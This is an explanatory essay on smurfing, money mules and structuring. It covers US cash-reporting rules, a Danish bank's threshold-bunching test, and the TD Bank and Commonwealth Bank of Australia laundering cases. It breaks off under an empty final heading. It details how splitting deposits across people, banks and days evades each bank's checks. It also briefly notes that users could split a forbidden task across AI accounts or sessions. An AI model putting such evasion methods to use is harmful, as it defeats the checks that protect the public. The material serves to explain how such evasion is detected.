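# Smurfing and money mule networks: laundering divided among many people and banks, and what it predicts for tasks divided among AI agents

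## How splitting money across people and banks defeats each bank's own checks

Money laundering means hiding the existence, source or use of criminal income and then making that income look legitimate, according to *The Cash Connection*, an October 1984 interim report by the President's Commission on Organized Crime. People who work against laundering usually divide it into three stages. In placement, the criminal gets cash into the financial system. In layering, transfers between accounts, firms and countries make the money hard to trace. In integration, the money comes back in a form that its owner can use openly, such as a house or the profits of a business. Guides for bank staff, like one in the trade magazine ACAMS Today, list warning signs for each stage.

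Placement is particularly hard for drug sellers because street sales bring in large amounts of cash, and United States banks have had to report large cash transactions to the government since 1970. Launderers responded by having many people carry small sums to many banks, so that no bank received enough to have to report it. A check that looks at only one customer or one institution can miss a total spread across several. Companies that run AI models face a similar problem when a user splits a forbidden task across several accounts or several sessions (separate runs of a model, which by default remembers nothing of its other runs).

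### Smurfs, structurers and mules

Structuring means arranging transactions to avoid a reporting rule, whether one person does it or many. Smurfing is structuring or laundering that spreads the money over several people or accounts, though some researchers use the two terms interchangeably. A money mule is a person whose account receives and passes on criminal money, knowingly or not. A nominee account is in one person's name but controlled by another. The principal is the person or organisation for whom all these people act.

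The word "smurf" comes from the crews that laundered drug cash in the 1980s, and refers to the small blue cartoon characters. The Los Angeles Times, in *Smurf-Buster Role Makes Banks Edgy* (1985), called the characters hyperactive and described a smurf as someone who takes cash to one bank after another, in amounts just below the reporting limit, and changes it into cashier's checks, which are easy to send abroad or pay into a business. A federal court in Los Angeles had just convicted seven Colombians of laundering $9.1 million this way through more than 500 bank branches.

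At that time it was not clear that the couriers were committing a crime. According to *2033. Structuring*, an archived page of the U.S. Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors, several federal appeals circuits did not treat structuring as an offence. Congress made it one in October 1986, effective January 1987. The current ban, *§ 1010.314 Structured transactions* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, prohibits structuring a transaction to evade the cash reports, attempting to do so, or helping someone else do so.

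### What a bank has to add up

A bank must file a currency transaction report (CTR) on any cash transaction of more than $10,000. In the 1980s the form asked for a name, address, Social Security number and occupation, which a person with drug money would want to hide. Banks filed 121,000 CTRs in 1979 and 535,000 in 1983, according to the President's Commission on Organized Crime, which called the filings a "constantly growing haystack".

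A $10,000 limit on single transactions would be easy to avoid, so banks also have to add up separate transactions and judge the total. Under *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* in the eCFR, a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows they are "by or on behalf of any person" and they total more than $10,000 in, or more than $10,000 out, during one business day. All its domestic branches count as one bank, and weekend and night deposits count towards the next business day.

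Written as a sum, the duty looks like this. Let x(i, b, d) be the cash that person i pays in at bank b on day d, and let K be the set of people whom bank b knows to be acting for the same principal. The bank files a CTR when

Σ x(i, b, d), over all i in K, is more than $10,000.

The sum covers one bank and one day, so it leaves out cash at another bank or on another day. K contains only the people whom the bank *knows* to belong together. If one man sends ten strangers to the bank and the bank doesn't know he sent them, it has ten sets of one person each.

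The other report, the confidential suspicious activity report (SAR), depends on the bank's judgement. A bank must send one to the authorities when transactions totalling $5,000 or more pass through it and it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that someone designed them to evade reporting, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Polk (2025). No one-day limit applies and suspicion is enough, so a SAR can catch a good deal that the CTR misses, but only if the bank notices something first. In October 2025, FinCEN (2025), the Treasury bureau that administers these rules, and the bank regulators jointly told banks that a transaction at or near $10,000 does not by itself oblige them to file a SAR, as the law firm Orrick explains in *FinCEN Issues FAQs Clarifying SAR Reporting Requirements* (2025).

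That answer is sensible, because a busy restaurant may well bank $9,000 a night. An alert on an innocent customer or transaction is a false positive, and it can harm the customer. The Los Angeles Times reported that Maurice Waller went to a Maryland bank with his $800 tax refund in sequentially numbered notes. A security officer at the branch called the police, who arrested him on suspicion of robbery. Waller sued the bank and won.

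Congress and the Treasury outlawed structuring across banks and days, but they require each bank to add up only its own transactions for a single day. The legal definition of structuring, as the FFIEC (the joint council of US bank regulators) quotes it, covers a person acting alone or with others, "at one or more financial institutions, on one or more days, in any manner".

### Ninety thousand dollars, ten people, five banks

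Suppose a launderer has $90,000 in cash. Ten people carry $9,000 each to five banks, two people to a bank, all on the same business day.

| Who adds | What they can add | Total | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank, customer by customer | One person's cash | $9,000 | No CTR |
| A bank, over both visitors | Two people's cash | $18,000 | A CTR only if the bank knows that both act for the same person |
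| The authorities | Reports from the five banks | $0, if nobody files | Nothing to investigate |
| The launderer | Everything | $90,000 | |

Every bank has records of $18,000 in cash, well over the limit, but doesn't know that the two deposits are connected and should be added together. Only the launderer knows that the deposits at all the banks total $90,000.

A launderer can split the amount, the identity of the depositor and the institution, and each does separate work. Splitting the amount alone achieves little within one day. One person who made ten deposits of $9,000 at a single bank would run straight into the aggregation rule, whichever branches he used. (Branches once offered more cover. The President's Commission on Organized Crime described Luis Pinto, a member of a cocaine ring, who often withdrew $10,000 from each of several branches of a Kentucky bank in a single day. The bank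 never told the authorities.)

Splitting the deposits among different people as well is a bigger step. If ten people each deposit $9,000 in cash at one bank on the same day, the bank's own ledger shows all $90,000, but no CTR is due. Somebody at the bank may still notice the ten deposits and file a SAR. Spreading them over five banks makes that much less likely, because two such deposits in a day are unremarkable. The seminar paper *Anonymous Digital Cash and Money Laundering* gives a longer list of what the couriers of the 1980s could vary, including tellers, accounts and the number of instruments they bought, but most of the items are finer versions of the same three kinds of split.

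To find the $90,000, a defender has to both get the banks' records into one place and work out which of them belong together. If all five banks searched a joint database by customer, they would find ten customers with $9,000 each and nobody over the limit. The customer is the aggregation key in this search, meaning the identity on which someone adds transactions up. In other settings the key may be an account or a user ID. Pooled records become useful with a better key. For instance, if the ten people later send their money to the same account, adding up transfers by receiving account reveals the $90,000. Analysts call a related pattern scatter-gather, in which one account pays several intermediaries who all pay the same destination. A shared address or telephone number might also work as a key.

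### What splitting costs the launderer

Launderers usually paid their helpers a 3% commission in 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times. That is $2,700 on the $90,000 and would be $273,000 on the Colombians' $9.1 million. Police estimated that a good smurf could visit 20 banks and launder $150,000 in a day, an average of $7,500 per bank.

Splitting money into smaller deposits means making more of them. *Business Week* reported in March 1985 that tellers had grown suspicious of sums just under $10,000 and that deposits were shrinking to $7,000 and even $5,000 (quoted in A Way with Words, under *smurfing*). Depositing $90,000 takes ten deposits of $9,000 or eighteen of $5,000. Each deposit could also mean waiting in line, and a federal prosecutor in Florida told the magazine that there was very little smurfing in New York City "because the lines are too long".

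Launderers also have to trust their couriers, because they cannot go to the police if a courier keeps the $9,000 in drug money he was handed. Police told the Los Angeles Times that smurfing organisations often consisted of relatives because handling large amounts of cash required trust. This is indirect evidence about theft, since it describes a precaution, not actual losses. But it suggests a limit on growth, because a launderer has only so many relatives. Recruiting strangers as mules removes that limit but brings back the risk of theft.

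Helpers also inform on others or give themselves away. Prosecutors in the 1980s went after couriers, hoping to work up to major dealers. In one Los Angeles case, a smurf objected that the transaction was under $10,000 when the bank began to fill in a report. Prosecutors used the remark as proof that the smurf knew the rule and meant to evade it. Mules who do not realise they are part of a scheme are attractive partly because they have less to tell.

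Each extra transaction also gives somebody another chance to notice the laundering. Moving $9.1 million in amounts of $10,000 or less takes at least 910 transactions. If each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of making a bank employee suspicious (a figure invented for illustration), the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^910, or about 60%, compared with about 1% for the ten deposits in the $90,000 example. Splitting therefore protects small sums much better than large ones, at least where one suspicious employee is enough to start an investigation.

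In the Los Angeles case, an officer at a single branch, at Sunset and Alvarado boulevards, told the Internal Revenue Service that money there seemed to be passing through smurfs' hands. A police dog smelled cocaine on the notes, and the inquiry that followed led to convictions over a scheme that used more than 500 branches. No bank had the total, which investigators assembled afterwards, starting from one bank's suspicion. The prosecutor Brian Sun said that "without the banks, we wouldn't be making these cases".

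A launderer who can corrupt a bank avoids most of these costs, so smurfing is for launderers who expect the bank to follow the rules. According to the President's Commission on Organized Crime, staff at the Great American Bank in Florida took a fee to process cash without filing CTRs, and more than $94 million went through between December 1982 and April 1984.

The reporting threshold determines how many pieces a launderer must split money into to avoid a report, and it may soon change. In July 2026, members of Congress from both parties pressed FinCEN's director to raise it from $10,000, as Roland (2026) reported in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties to raise AML reporting cutoffs*. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department was working on higher thresholds that would take account of how long a bank had known its customer, according to PYMNTS's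 *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). The aim is to relieve smaller banks of paperwork, and there is a case for it given how many reports banks file. But splitting $90,000 takes at least nine pieces under a $10,000 limit and only three under a $30,000 one, so a higher threshold would leave launderers with fewer helpers to pay and fewer tellers to get past.

### Looking for smurfs in a Danish bank

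Because the $10,000 figure is well known, banks add checks of their own, called transaction monitoring, in which automated rules or models flag transactions for staff to review. Many of these rules are still simple thresholds, which the banks keep secret. *Searching for Smurfs* (Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer, 2023) describes a launderer who weighs the expected punishment against the cost of handling many small transactions. A launderer who does not know the threshold has to stay far below it and pay for the extra splitting, while one who knows it can go just under. A leaked threshold would therefore be valuable, and a leak is a realistic worry because bank employees have helped launderers before.

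The paper, published in the *Journal of Quantitative Criminology* in 2025, offers a test based on payment sizes. If launderers know the threshold, there should be unusually many payments just below it and unusually few just above. Economists call this bunching and have long studied it in tax returns, where people report incomes just below the level at which a higher rate starts.

The difficulty is to say how many payments "too many" is. The method starts by taking the logarithm of every payment and subtracting the logarithm of the threshold, so that the threshold sits at zero. It sorts the payments into the bins of a histogram and sets aside a window around zero, one bin below and up to three bins above. It then fits a smooth curve (a high-degree polynomial) to the bins outside the window only, and reads off what the curve implies for the bins inside. That gives an estimate of how payments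 would look if nobody were dodging the threshold. The test statistic adds the surplus below the threshold to the shortfall above it, as a share of all payments:

ζ = Σ below (observed − expected) + Σ above (expected − observed).

To allow for chance, the researchers redrew the data 10,000 times at random and recalculated ζ each time. If the fifth percentile of the results was above zero, they took this as a sign of smurfing.

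They first tried this on artificial data in which they had split a known fraction of payments. When they split 0.5%, every version of the test detected it. At 0.1%, the results depended on the size of the data set. With 250,000 payments, two of the three versions detected the splitting. With 50,000, none did, so 49 large payments split into 106 smaller ones went undetected.

The real data came from Spar Nord, a Danish bank with about 440,000 clients, where Jensen worked. Jensen and colleagues tested two types of payment from 2019, about 50,000 of type A and 250,000 of type B, and did not disclose what the types were. They found no sign of smurfing in either. The closest to a positive result was one version of the test on type B, which gave an estimate of 0.12% with a lower limit of −0.01%. The bank later abolished its type A threshold, which allowed a second check. If launderers had been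 keeping payments below the threshold, the spread of payment sizes should have changed when it was removed. The researchers compared the last month under the threshold with the same period a year later and found no significant difference (p = 0.26). Comparisons that reached back more than two months did show a difference, which they attributed to Denmark's Covid-19 lockdown.

For type A, this result is somewhat less reassuring than the simulations suggest. In the artificial data, breaking up 0.5% of payments raised the estimate by about 1.5 percentage points when the window reached two bins above the threshold. In the real type A data, the estimate for that window was −3.22%, so the curve was already off by about three points in the opposite direction. Adding 1.5 points would still leave the estimate well below zero, so smurfing on the scale detected every time in the simulations could have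 gone unnoticed there. With the narrower window, the same addition gives about 0.3%, roughly the size of the margin of error. The type B result looks more reliable because the estimates are close to zero and the data set is five times as large.

More importantly, the test detects only launderers who know a threshold and keep their payments just below it. It misses those who guess and stay well below to be safe, and those who use a type of payment that the researchers did not examine. The null result is therefore mainly evidence that nobody had leaked two of one bank's thresholds. Jensen and colleagues say that the method's assumptions remain untested, and that the result raises confidence in the bank's controls without proving that they work.

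The histogram also shows payment sizes but no names, so two deposits of $9,000 look the same whether they come from two shopkeepers or from two couriers with the same employer. If a launderer had divided a sum between Spar Nord and four other banks, Spar Nord's data would have included only part of it, and no test of the payment sizes in that data could have revealed the rest.

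## TD Bank: laundering through other people's accounts, 2018 to 2023

In October 2024 TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money, file inaccurate cash reports and run inadequate controls against laundering. As part of the plea, it accepted the Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts* as true. Three laundering networks had moved at least $671 million through its accounts. The largest deposited hundreds of thousands of dollars in cash at a time, under other people's names. Another withdrew small sums from cash machines in Colombia, using cards it got by bribing TD staff.

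### One depositor, many account holders

Da Ying Sze, whom TD employees knew as David, and his associates moved about $474 million through the bank's branches in five states between January 2018 and February 2021. He used nominee accounts, held in the names of other people and of shell companies (companies with no real business) that those people had set up for him. He brought in the cash himself, sometimes more than $1 million in a day, and immediately moved it out by wire transfer or as official bank checks, which the bank guarantees. On July 21, 2020, he put through $372,000 in cash at a branch in midtown Manhattan while the account holder sat in the background. He put through another $290,000 at a different branch the same day.

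This is nearly the reverse of what the smurfs of the 1980s did. David varied only the names on the accounts, and his deposits were so large that TD had to file CTRs on them. TD filed the CTRs but named the wrong person. A CTR has to identify whoever hands over the cash as well as the account holder. TD's form came with the account holder's details already filled in, and staff regularly failed to add the person making the deposit. For the $372,000, the bank listed the shell companies and their nominal owners as customers acting on their own behalf.

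TD filed 564 inaccurate reports of this kind between June 2019 and February 2021, covering $412.9 million. Only 20 reports on the network's accounts gave any sign of David's involvement. The average inaccurate report covered about $732,000, or 73 times the reporting threshold. If David had hidden the amounts instead of his involvement, he would have needed nearly 46,000 deposits of $9,000 each.

CTRs from all banks go to FinCEN, so the government had records of most of the money, but it lacked the identifier needed to add the deposits together. An analyst who searched the reports for people depositing unusual amounts of cash would have found a string of shell companies and their owners, each with part of the total, rather than one man with more than $400 million in deposits.

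Branch employees could link the transactions to David because they knew him by sight. In August 2020, one branch manager emailed another, "You guys really need to shut this down LOL." In February 2021, an employee saw that the network had bought more than $1 million in official checks with cash in one day, and asked how that was not money laundering. A back-office colleague replied, "Oh it 100% is."

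Some employees reported the activity through internal referrals to the bank's anti-laundering department, which was short of staff and had a backlog. In August 2020 a manager there approved a procedure that let the department tell branches to stop sending referrals about a customer it already knew about, unless the activity changed or went on for more than 60 days. Several employees took this to mean that the bank was comfortable with the activity. The executive in charge of TD's US anti-laundering programme also received regular reports in 2020 that singled out the network's accounts. One showed that two of its companies had bought $8.5 million in official checks, $8.3 million of it with cash. She said she had not read the reports carefully because she assumed other executives were getting them too, but she was the only recipient.

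TD did eventually file SARs on the network. They left out David and covered only about 70% of the suspicious activity.

### The assistant manager

Wilfredo Aquino, an assistant manager at a midtown Manhattan branch, handled more of the network's transactions there than anyone else. According to the charges in the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Wilfredo Aquino*, he issued about 1,680 official checks worth more than $92 million and never named David on a CTR. When the account holder was absent, Aquino accepted a photo of their ID on David's phone or another device. David gave him about $11,490 in gift cards.

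In November 2020 Aquino learned that TD was closing four of the network's accounts. He told a colleague that the customers had "other relationships" with the bank, and in December he helped David open at least two new accounts in other names. David could therefore replace closed accounts within weeks. On February 17, 2021, TD sent its New York branches a fraud alert that, unlike the closures, dealt with David and his scheme directly. Aquino took $490,000 in cash from David that day. The next day he texted David, "Sorry I can't do the cash deposit anymore". The alert was not the only pressure on Aquino, since TD had closed many of the accounts by then and his supervisors were asking questions.

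Aquino pleaded guilty in January 2026 to conspiring to launder money (IRS, *TD Bank insider pleads guilty to facilitating $2m in money laundering*, 2026). A federal court sentenced him in July to 46 months in prison (Department of Justice, *Two TD Bank Insiders Sentenced for Facilitating Money Laundering, Fraud*).

The bribes were cheap. David gave bank employees at least $57,000 in gift cards and other gifts, or about 12 cents for every $1,000 he moved through TD. His own fee was 1 to 2% of the cash, according to the IRS's *Queens man admits orchestrating $653 million money laundering conspiracy* (2022), or about $4.7 million to $9.5 million on $474 million. Bribery probably doesn't explain all the inaccurate CTRs, though. They came from dozens of employees at numerous branches, and the pre-filled form made the omission easy for employees who had taken nothing.

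### Colombia, $225 at a time

TD had no branches in Colombia, but its customers withdrew $28.6 million from cash machines there in 2018 and $151.8 million in 2021. The 2021 total came from 675,570 withdrawals on 12,227 accounts, according to the Department of Justice. The average withdrawal was about $225, and the average account had about 55 withdrawals totaling about $12,400 that year.

Some of this money was surely legitimate, since some of TD's more than ten million US customers travel to Colombia or have family there. Prosecutors gave no figure for the criminal share.

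An account with average use would have been almost impossible to pick out, because one withdrawal of $225 a week looks like the spending of a student living in Bogotá. A daily limit per account anywhere near the CTR rule's $10,000 would have caught nothing. An annual limit would have had to be below $12,400 to catch even the average account, and it would then have caught the student too.

Some of the launderers' accounts, however, handled far more money than average. One network moved more than $39 million to Colombia through about thirty TD accounts between November 2019 and November 2022. It collected money at various banks, wired it to TD and immediately withdrew it in Colombia. If the money was spread evenly, each account handled about $430,000 a year, or 35 times the average.

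| What someone adds up | Total |
|---|---|
| One withdrawal (2021 average) | $225 |
| One account for a year (2021 average) | $12,400 |
| One of this network's accounts for a year | about $430,000 |
| All of this network's accounts for a year | about $13 million |
| All TD withdrawals in Colombia in 2021 | $151.8 million |

The network withdrew so much from each account by using many debit cards. TD limited business accounts to 15 cards but didn't enforce the limit, and some of the network's accounts had as many as 46. With that many cards, the network could withdraw 40 to 50 times the daily limit for a personal account. A limit on each account's total withdrawals would have stopped this at once, however many cards the network held. The network could have responded by opening more accounts and withdrawing less from each, so such a limit would have made the scheme harder to run without ending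 it.

TD could also have grouped activity by more useful details than the account, such as a shared address or passport. In April 2019, a new analysis team in the anti-laundering department looked at 74 accounts that were sending money to Colombia. Some had the same opening date and address, and the activity was concentrated at certain branches. The network also reused Venezuelan passports across accounts. These links were all in TD's own records, so TD could have found them without help from another bank.

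The analysts recommended training branch staff, searching for similar accounts, investigating possible inside help and reviewing the rules on opening accounts. Their findings reached the top of the department by September. TD adopted none of the recommendations in the next eighteen months. Managers discussed changing branch policy but dropped the idea because it would require extra staff and affect what the bank called the "customer experience".

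### Counting accounts by employee

The analysts were right to suspect inside help. Five TD employees opened accounts for the launderers, issued cards and unblocked the ones that the bank had frozen, for bribes of $50 to $2,500 an account. The accounts that they opened sent more than $39 million to Colombia in 194,940 withdrawals, an average of $200 each. (This sum overlaps with the $39 million of the network above, because two of the five opened accounts for it.)

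Oscar Nunez-Flores, who worked at a branch in Scotch Plains, New Jersey, opened dozens of accounts for shell companies, often with no customer present. According to the Department of Justice's *TD Bank Insider Pleads Guilty to Facilitating Colombian ATM Money Laundering Scheme*, more than 600 debit cards were issued for these accounts and used to make over 120,000 withdrawals. In Florida, Leonardo Ayala issued more than 150 cards for six business accounts that another employee had opened in Scotch Plains. The Department of Justice's *Former TD Bank Employee Pleads Guilty to Accepting Bribes* reports that the cards were used to withdraw about $4.7 million in under six months, an average of nearly $800,000 per account. The launderers had thus divided the work inside the bank too, between employees more than a thousand miles apart.

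Some of this would have been hard to miss if TD had grouped accounts by the employee who opened them. One of the five employees opened more than a hundred accounts for people who were not present, including one while the branch was closed. Another opened dozens for foreign citizens who all gave the same Miami address. TD did not identify any of the five until police arrested one in October 2023. It then helped the police find similar conduct by the others, which suggests that the evidence was already available.

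Prosecutions continue. Ayala received a two-year sentence, according to the Department of Justice's *TD Bank Insider Sentenced to Prison for Accepting Bribes*. In October 2026 another former employee admitted taking bribes to open accounts through which $4.8 million went to Colombian cash machines, according to Law360's *Ex-TD Bank Worker Admits Role In $4.8M Laundering Scheme*. *Empleado de banco en EU se declara culpable de lavar 4.8 mdd* (Castillo, 2026) identifies him as Gerardo Aquino of Florida. He is not the Aquino from the Manhattan branch.

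### Moving to the bank with the weakest checks

The launderer in the $90,000 example spread his deposits evenly over five banks, which makes sense if all five apply the same checks. Real banks' checks differ, and both David and the Colombian network put most of their money through TD.

David's operation moved about $653 million between 2016 and 2021, of which about $179 million, a little over a quarter, did not go through TD. The charges in the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Da Ying Sze* give some idea of where else he banked. Prosecutors sought forfeiture of property that included the contents of 14 accounts: five at Citibank, three at Amerasia Bank, two each at Royal Business Bank and Capital One, and one each at Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase. The list gives no account holders, balances or turnover, so it doesn't show how much money each bank handled or whether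 any of them grew suspicious. David explained that he had tried numerous institutions and that TD had by far the most permissive policies.

He seems to have carried on after TD shut him out in February 2021. The charges cover the period up to May of that year, when investigators seized $3.6 million in cash from him and his associates in Queens.

The Colombian network made about 70% of its withdrawals, by value, from TD accounts. At a meeting in September 2019, several mid-level executives from TD's anti-laundering department acknowledged that such withdrawals had grown because launderers were coming to TD after other banks brought in safeguards against this kind of laundering. They agreed that TD would have to change its branch policies to keep launderers out. Criminologists call it displacement when offenders move from a protected target to a less protected one.

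The executives were well placed to know what their competitors were doing, and they had no obvious reason to invent an explanation that made TD look bad. But they gave an impression, without figures from the other banks. David's remark is weaker evidence, since a man pleading guilty has reason to say what prosecutors want to hear. Withdrawals in Colombia from TD accounts rose more than fivefold in three years, which fits displacement. However, TD also charged nothing for withdrawals in Colombia on some types of account, and some of its employees took bribes. Both would have attracted launderers even if no other bank had changed its policies. A proper test would check whether withdrawals at the other banks fell as TD's rose.

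If the executives were right, the other banks' safeguards may still have made some launderers give up, and probably made others pay more or wait longer. A bank cannot measure this from its own records, because a launderer who has quit and one who has moved to TD both show up as a closed account. Section 314(b) of US law allows the bank that closed the account to warn TD, but a warning would have helped only if TD acted on it, and TD was not acting on warnings from its own tellers.

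### The transactions TD did not monitor

From January 2018 to April 2024, TD's automated monitoring covered about 8% of its transactions by number and 26% by value. The 14.6 billion unmonitored transactions were worth more than $18.3 trillion, according to the Department of Justice. They included most checks, transfers between TD accounts, and all domestic payments through the automated clearing house, the electronic system used to pay many American salaries and bills. Many of these payments carried little risk, so the unmonitored share doesn't measure how much laundering TD missed.

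The gap did matter to the third network, which claimed to trade in diamonds, gold and jewellery. From March 2021 it used at least five shell companies with accounts at TD. It paid more than $122 million in cash into one account and passed nearly all of it on to the others. TD knew from the start that the companies were connected, because they had the same signatories, but it didn't monitor internal transfers. In about 2011 it had also switched off its rules on large cash deposits by businesses, meaning to recalibrate them, and it left them off until late 2022. Prosecutors calculate that one of those rules would have raised about 161 alerts on the network's main account, and another 271 on David's business accounts.

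TD added no new monitoring rules from 2014 to late 2022, and removed at least nine. Senior executives expected each department's budget to stay flat from year to year, which held back several improvements. In 2020 TD did extend two existing rules to cover Zelle, a service for payments between individuals, but Zelle payments could hardly ever trigger them. The rules flagged personal customers with more than $10,000 in deposits or $9,000 in transfers over five days, and TD already capped a customer's Zelle payments at $10,000 over thirty days.

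Better monitoring would probably have made a large difference to the jewellery network. TD filed no SAR on it until law enforcement contacted the bank in April 2022, after nearly $120 million had gone through. A large difference seems less likely for David's network. One member of the team that received referrals had already called it "a thorn in our side", and the 271 additional alerts would have gone to a department that was telling branches to send it less.

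TD was slow to close accounts even after it had decided to drop a customer. For much of the period, a single employee processed thousands of closure requests a year. From 2018 through 2021, the average closure took nearly four months, and complex ones took more than five. Customers TD had decided to drop put through another $5.16 billion before their accounts were closed. David's network and the Colombian one put through $168.4 million after TD had decided to close the accounts.

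TD agreed to pay a criminal fine of $1.43 billion and to forfeit $452 million. The full settlement came to $3.1 billion in penalties, according to American Banker's *Ex-TD employee pleads guilty to helping move $26M to Colombia*. That is more than four times what the three networks had moved. The settlement also capped TD's US assets at $434 billion, and the bank expects to spend over $1 billion improving its risk management. A judge approved the plea deal with five years of probation, according to American Banker's *Judge approves TD Bank plea deal, including five years of probation*. Penalties this large matter for displacement because they give every bank a reason not to have the weakest checks.

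### Matching cartel dollars with people who want dollars

Sze charged 1 to 2%, while smurfs in 1985 got 3% just for carrying the cash. A likely reason is that networks like his have a second source of income. In August 2025, FinCEN (2025) warned banks about Chinese money laundering networks that work for Mexican drug cartels. The advisory cites Sze's conviction for bribing bank staff, according to Global Trade Review's *US fires warning over Mexican cartels, Chinese money laundering networks*.

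The business depends on two sets of currency controls. Since 2010, Mexico has generally limited an individual's deposits of dollar notes to $4,000 a month, so cartels can't easily bank the large amounts of cash they earn from selling drugs in the United States. China lets each citizen convert only about $50,000 worth of renminbi a year, so wealthy Chinese people who want to make purchases such as a house in California are short of dollars. The networks sell the cartels' dollars to such buyers.

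Suppose a cartel hands the network $100,000 in New York. Almost immediately, a partner in Mexico pays pesos worth $98,000 into the cartel's account there. The network now owns the dollars and finds a Chinese buyer for them. The buyer transfers renminbi worth $105,000 to an account in China controlled by another partner, and the network makes the $100,000 available to the buyer in the United States. The partner in China then sells the renminbi for pesos to an importer in Mexico who has Chinese suppliers to pay, which replenishes the network's stock of pesos in Mexico. (The amounts are invented, though the 2% charge to the cartel matches David's fee.) FinCEN calls the paired payments mirror transactions. Most of the profit comes from the Chinese buyer, so the network can charge the cartel a low fee.

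In this example, the network splits the deal by country as well as by person, and no money crosses a border. A Mexican bank handles a payment in pesos, a Chinese bank handles one in renminbi, and neither has a record of the cash in New York.

These networks still need mules and nominee accounts to get the cash into an American bank. They often recruit Chinese students, whose visas restrict the jobs they can take. Some recruits don't realise they are doing anything illegal and believe they are helping other Chinese citizens get dollars.

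### What $312 billion in suspicious transactions means

In *Chinese Money Laundering Networks*, published the same day, FinCEN linked 137,153 reports from 1,038 financial institutions to suspected networks of this kind. The reports, filed from 2020 to 2024, described about $312 billion in suspicious activity. David's $474 million at TD would be 0.15% of that.

The comparison exaggerates the larger figure, because the $312 billion is a total of reported suspicious activity, not of laundered money. FinCEN points out that the total can include attempted transactions, a customer's legal business and follow-up reports that repeat earlier sums. Banks can also count the same money both when it arrives and when it leaves. If a mule deposits $100,000 of drug money at one bank, wires it to a second and then to a third, which pays it out for a house, each bank could report $100,000 in and $100,000 out,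 for a total of $600,000 in suspicious activity.

The total also depends heavily on a minority of very large reports. The mean report covered about $2.3 million, but the median was only about $86,000, so the smaller half of the reports add up to at most $5.9 billion, less than 2% of the total. A few large reports that included a company's legitimate turnover could add billions to the total.

The figures also leave out whatever banks failed to notice or report. TD's SARs on David's network missed about 30% of the suspicious activity. The 46,360 reports on cash deposits, which cover over $33 billion, are closer to what David did but have the same problems. FinCEN's *Treasury Convenes Financial Institutions and Law Enforcement* says the agency has since received more than 500 further reports describing about $7.1 billion. Some of those transactions date back to December 2018, so that sum doesn't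 measure new laundering either.

FinCEN's analysts chose the reports by searching for subjects with Chinese passports and for certain keywords, then removed false positives. Because the search started from Chinese passports, the results don't show how common laundering is among Chinese citizens compared with anyone else. The search also relied on banks having named the right people. A SAR that left out David could be counted only because of the people whose names were on the accounts he used.

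## Commonwealth Bank of Australia: cash deposit machines and innocent account holders

TD's tellers could connect David's deposits because they knew his face. At Commonwealth Bank of Australia, launderers deposited their cash through machines, so no teller could recognise them. AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence agency and anti-laundering regulator, sued the bank in August 2017. The two sides settled in June 2018, and the bank published the agreed facts with its announcement, *CBA and AUSTRAC resolve AML/CTF proceedings subject to Federal Court approval* (2018).

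The bank introduced the machines in May 2012. Each took up to 200 notes at a time, or A$20,000 in hundreds, and credited the money at once to the chosen account, from which it could be sent abroad. Anyone with a card from any bank could use one, and there was no daily limit until November 2017. The bank acknowledged that cash "could be deposited anonymously at any time at hundreds of locations". Deposits grew from A$868,825 in May 2012, when there were five machines, to about A$1.7 billion in May 2017, when there were 805.

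Australian banks must file a threshold transaction report, the counterpart of the US CTR, on cash transactions of A$10,000 or more. They must also file a suspicious matter report, the counterpart of the US SAR, within three business days of forming a suspicion.

### Thirty accounts and one holder in Hong Kong

One syndicate paid A$20.6 million into the machines between 24 December 2014 and 24 August 2015, according to AUSTRAC's *Amended Statement of Claim* (2017). It used 30 accounts, 29 of them in false names. All but 63 of its 2,525 deposits were under A$10,000, and the average was about A$8,200. Nearly all the money then went overseas in 503 transfers. Two men charged over the scheme, Yuen Hong Fung and Kha Weng Foong, received prison sentences of more than six and five years respectively.

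The syndicate made small deposits, but they added up to nearly A$690,000 per account on average, so the total for a single account was enough to arouse suspicion. On 14 April 2015 the bank's staff also filed a report that linked sixteen of the accounts, because 97% of the cash paid into them had gone on to a single account in Hong Kong. Over the next eleven weeks, most of the money went to other Hong Kong accounts, mainly a second one with the same holder. Someone adding up the transfers by account holder rather than by account number would have seen the flow continue, even though less money was going to the first account.

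The bank had found a good aggregation key but left the accounts open. Between that report and the end of June, they received another A$9.2 million, almost two-thirds of their total for the half-year. On 1 July the Australian Federal Police asked the bank to block withdrawals but keep accepting deposits, so that officers could seize the cash before it left the country. By then the syndicate had begun using eleven new accounts opened online under false names, and by late August it had put A$4.8 million through them.

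### Why 53,506 reports were late

When the machines were new, the bank's software found large cash deposits by searching for two transaction codes. In November 2012 staff added a third code, 5000, to remove an error message in online banking, but nobody added it to the search. For nearly three years the bank filed no threshold reports on deposits with that code. It failed to report 53,506 deposits worth A$624.7 million, about 95% of the reportable deposits at its machines.

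AUSTRAC discovered the gap after the bank filed a suspicious matter report in August 2015 that mentioned two large machine deposits. AUSTRAC could not find the threshold reports that the bank should have filed for them. The bank filed all the missing reports by late September.

Those reports would have done little to expose the syndicate with the thirty accounts, since only 63 of its deposits were large enough to require one. They mattered more for launderers who didn't split their deposits. AUSTRAC counted A$44.8 million in machine deposits to accounts involved in criminal cases, and about A$17.9 million of it arrived in amounts of A$10,000 or more. One customer linked to another syndicate accounted for 504 of the late reports, for deposits averaging about A$10,600.

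Two other failures also hid smaller deposits. A faulty data merger left 778,370 accounts without the personal-or-commercial label that the monitoring rules needed to work properly. Analysts followed a "3 month policy" of not reporting a customer again for similar behaviour within three months, much as TD told its branches to stop repeat referrals. One analyst saw "no added value" in reporting deposits that resembled those in an earlier report. But the authorities would have learned from a repeat report that the laundering was continuing and how much more money had gone through.

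In the Federal Court of Australia's *Chief Executive Officer of the Australian Transaction Reports and Analysis Centre* (2018), Justice Yates approved the two sides' proposed penalty of A$700 million, about 7% of the bank's annual profit. The penalty included A$125 million for the 53,506 late threshold reports, or roughly A$2,300 each, and A$55 million for 40 failures under the three-month policy, or nearly A$1.4 million each. The coding error was an accident, while the bank chose the three-month policy deliberately but wrongly believed it was lawful. The judge found that the bank had not meant to break the law in either case.

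### What a deposit limit does

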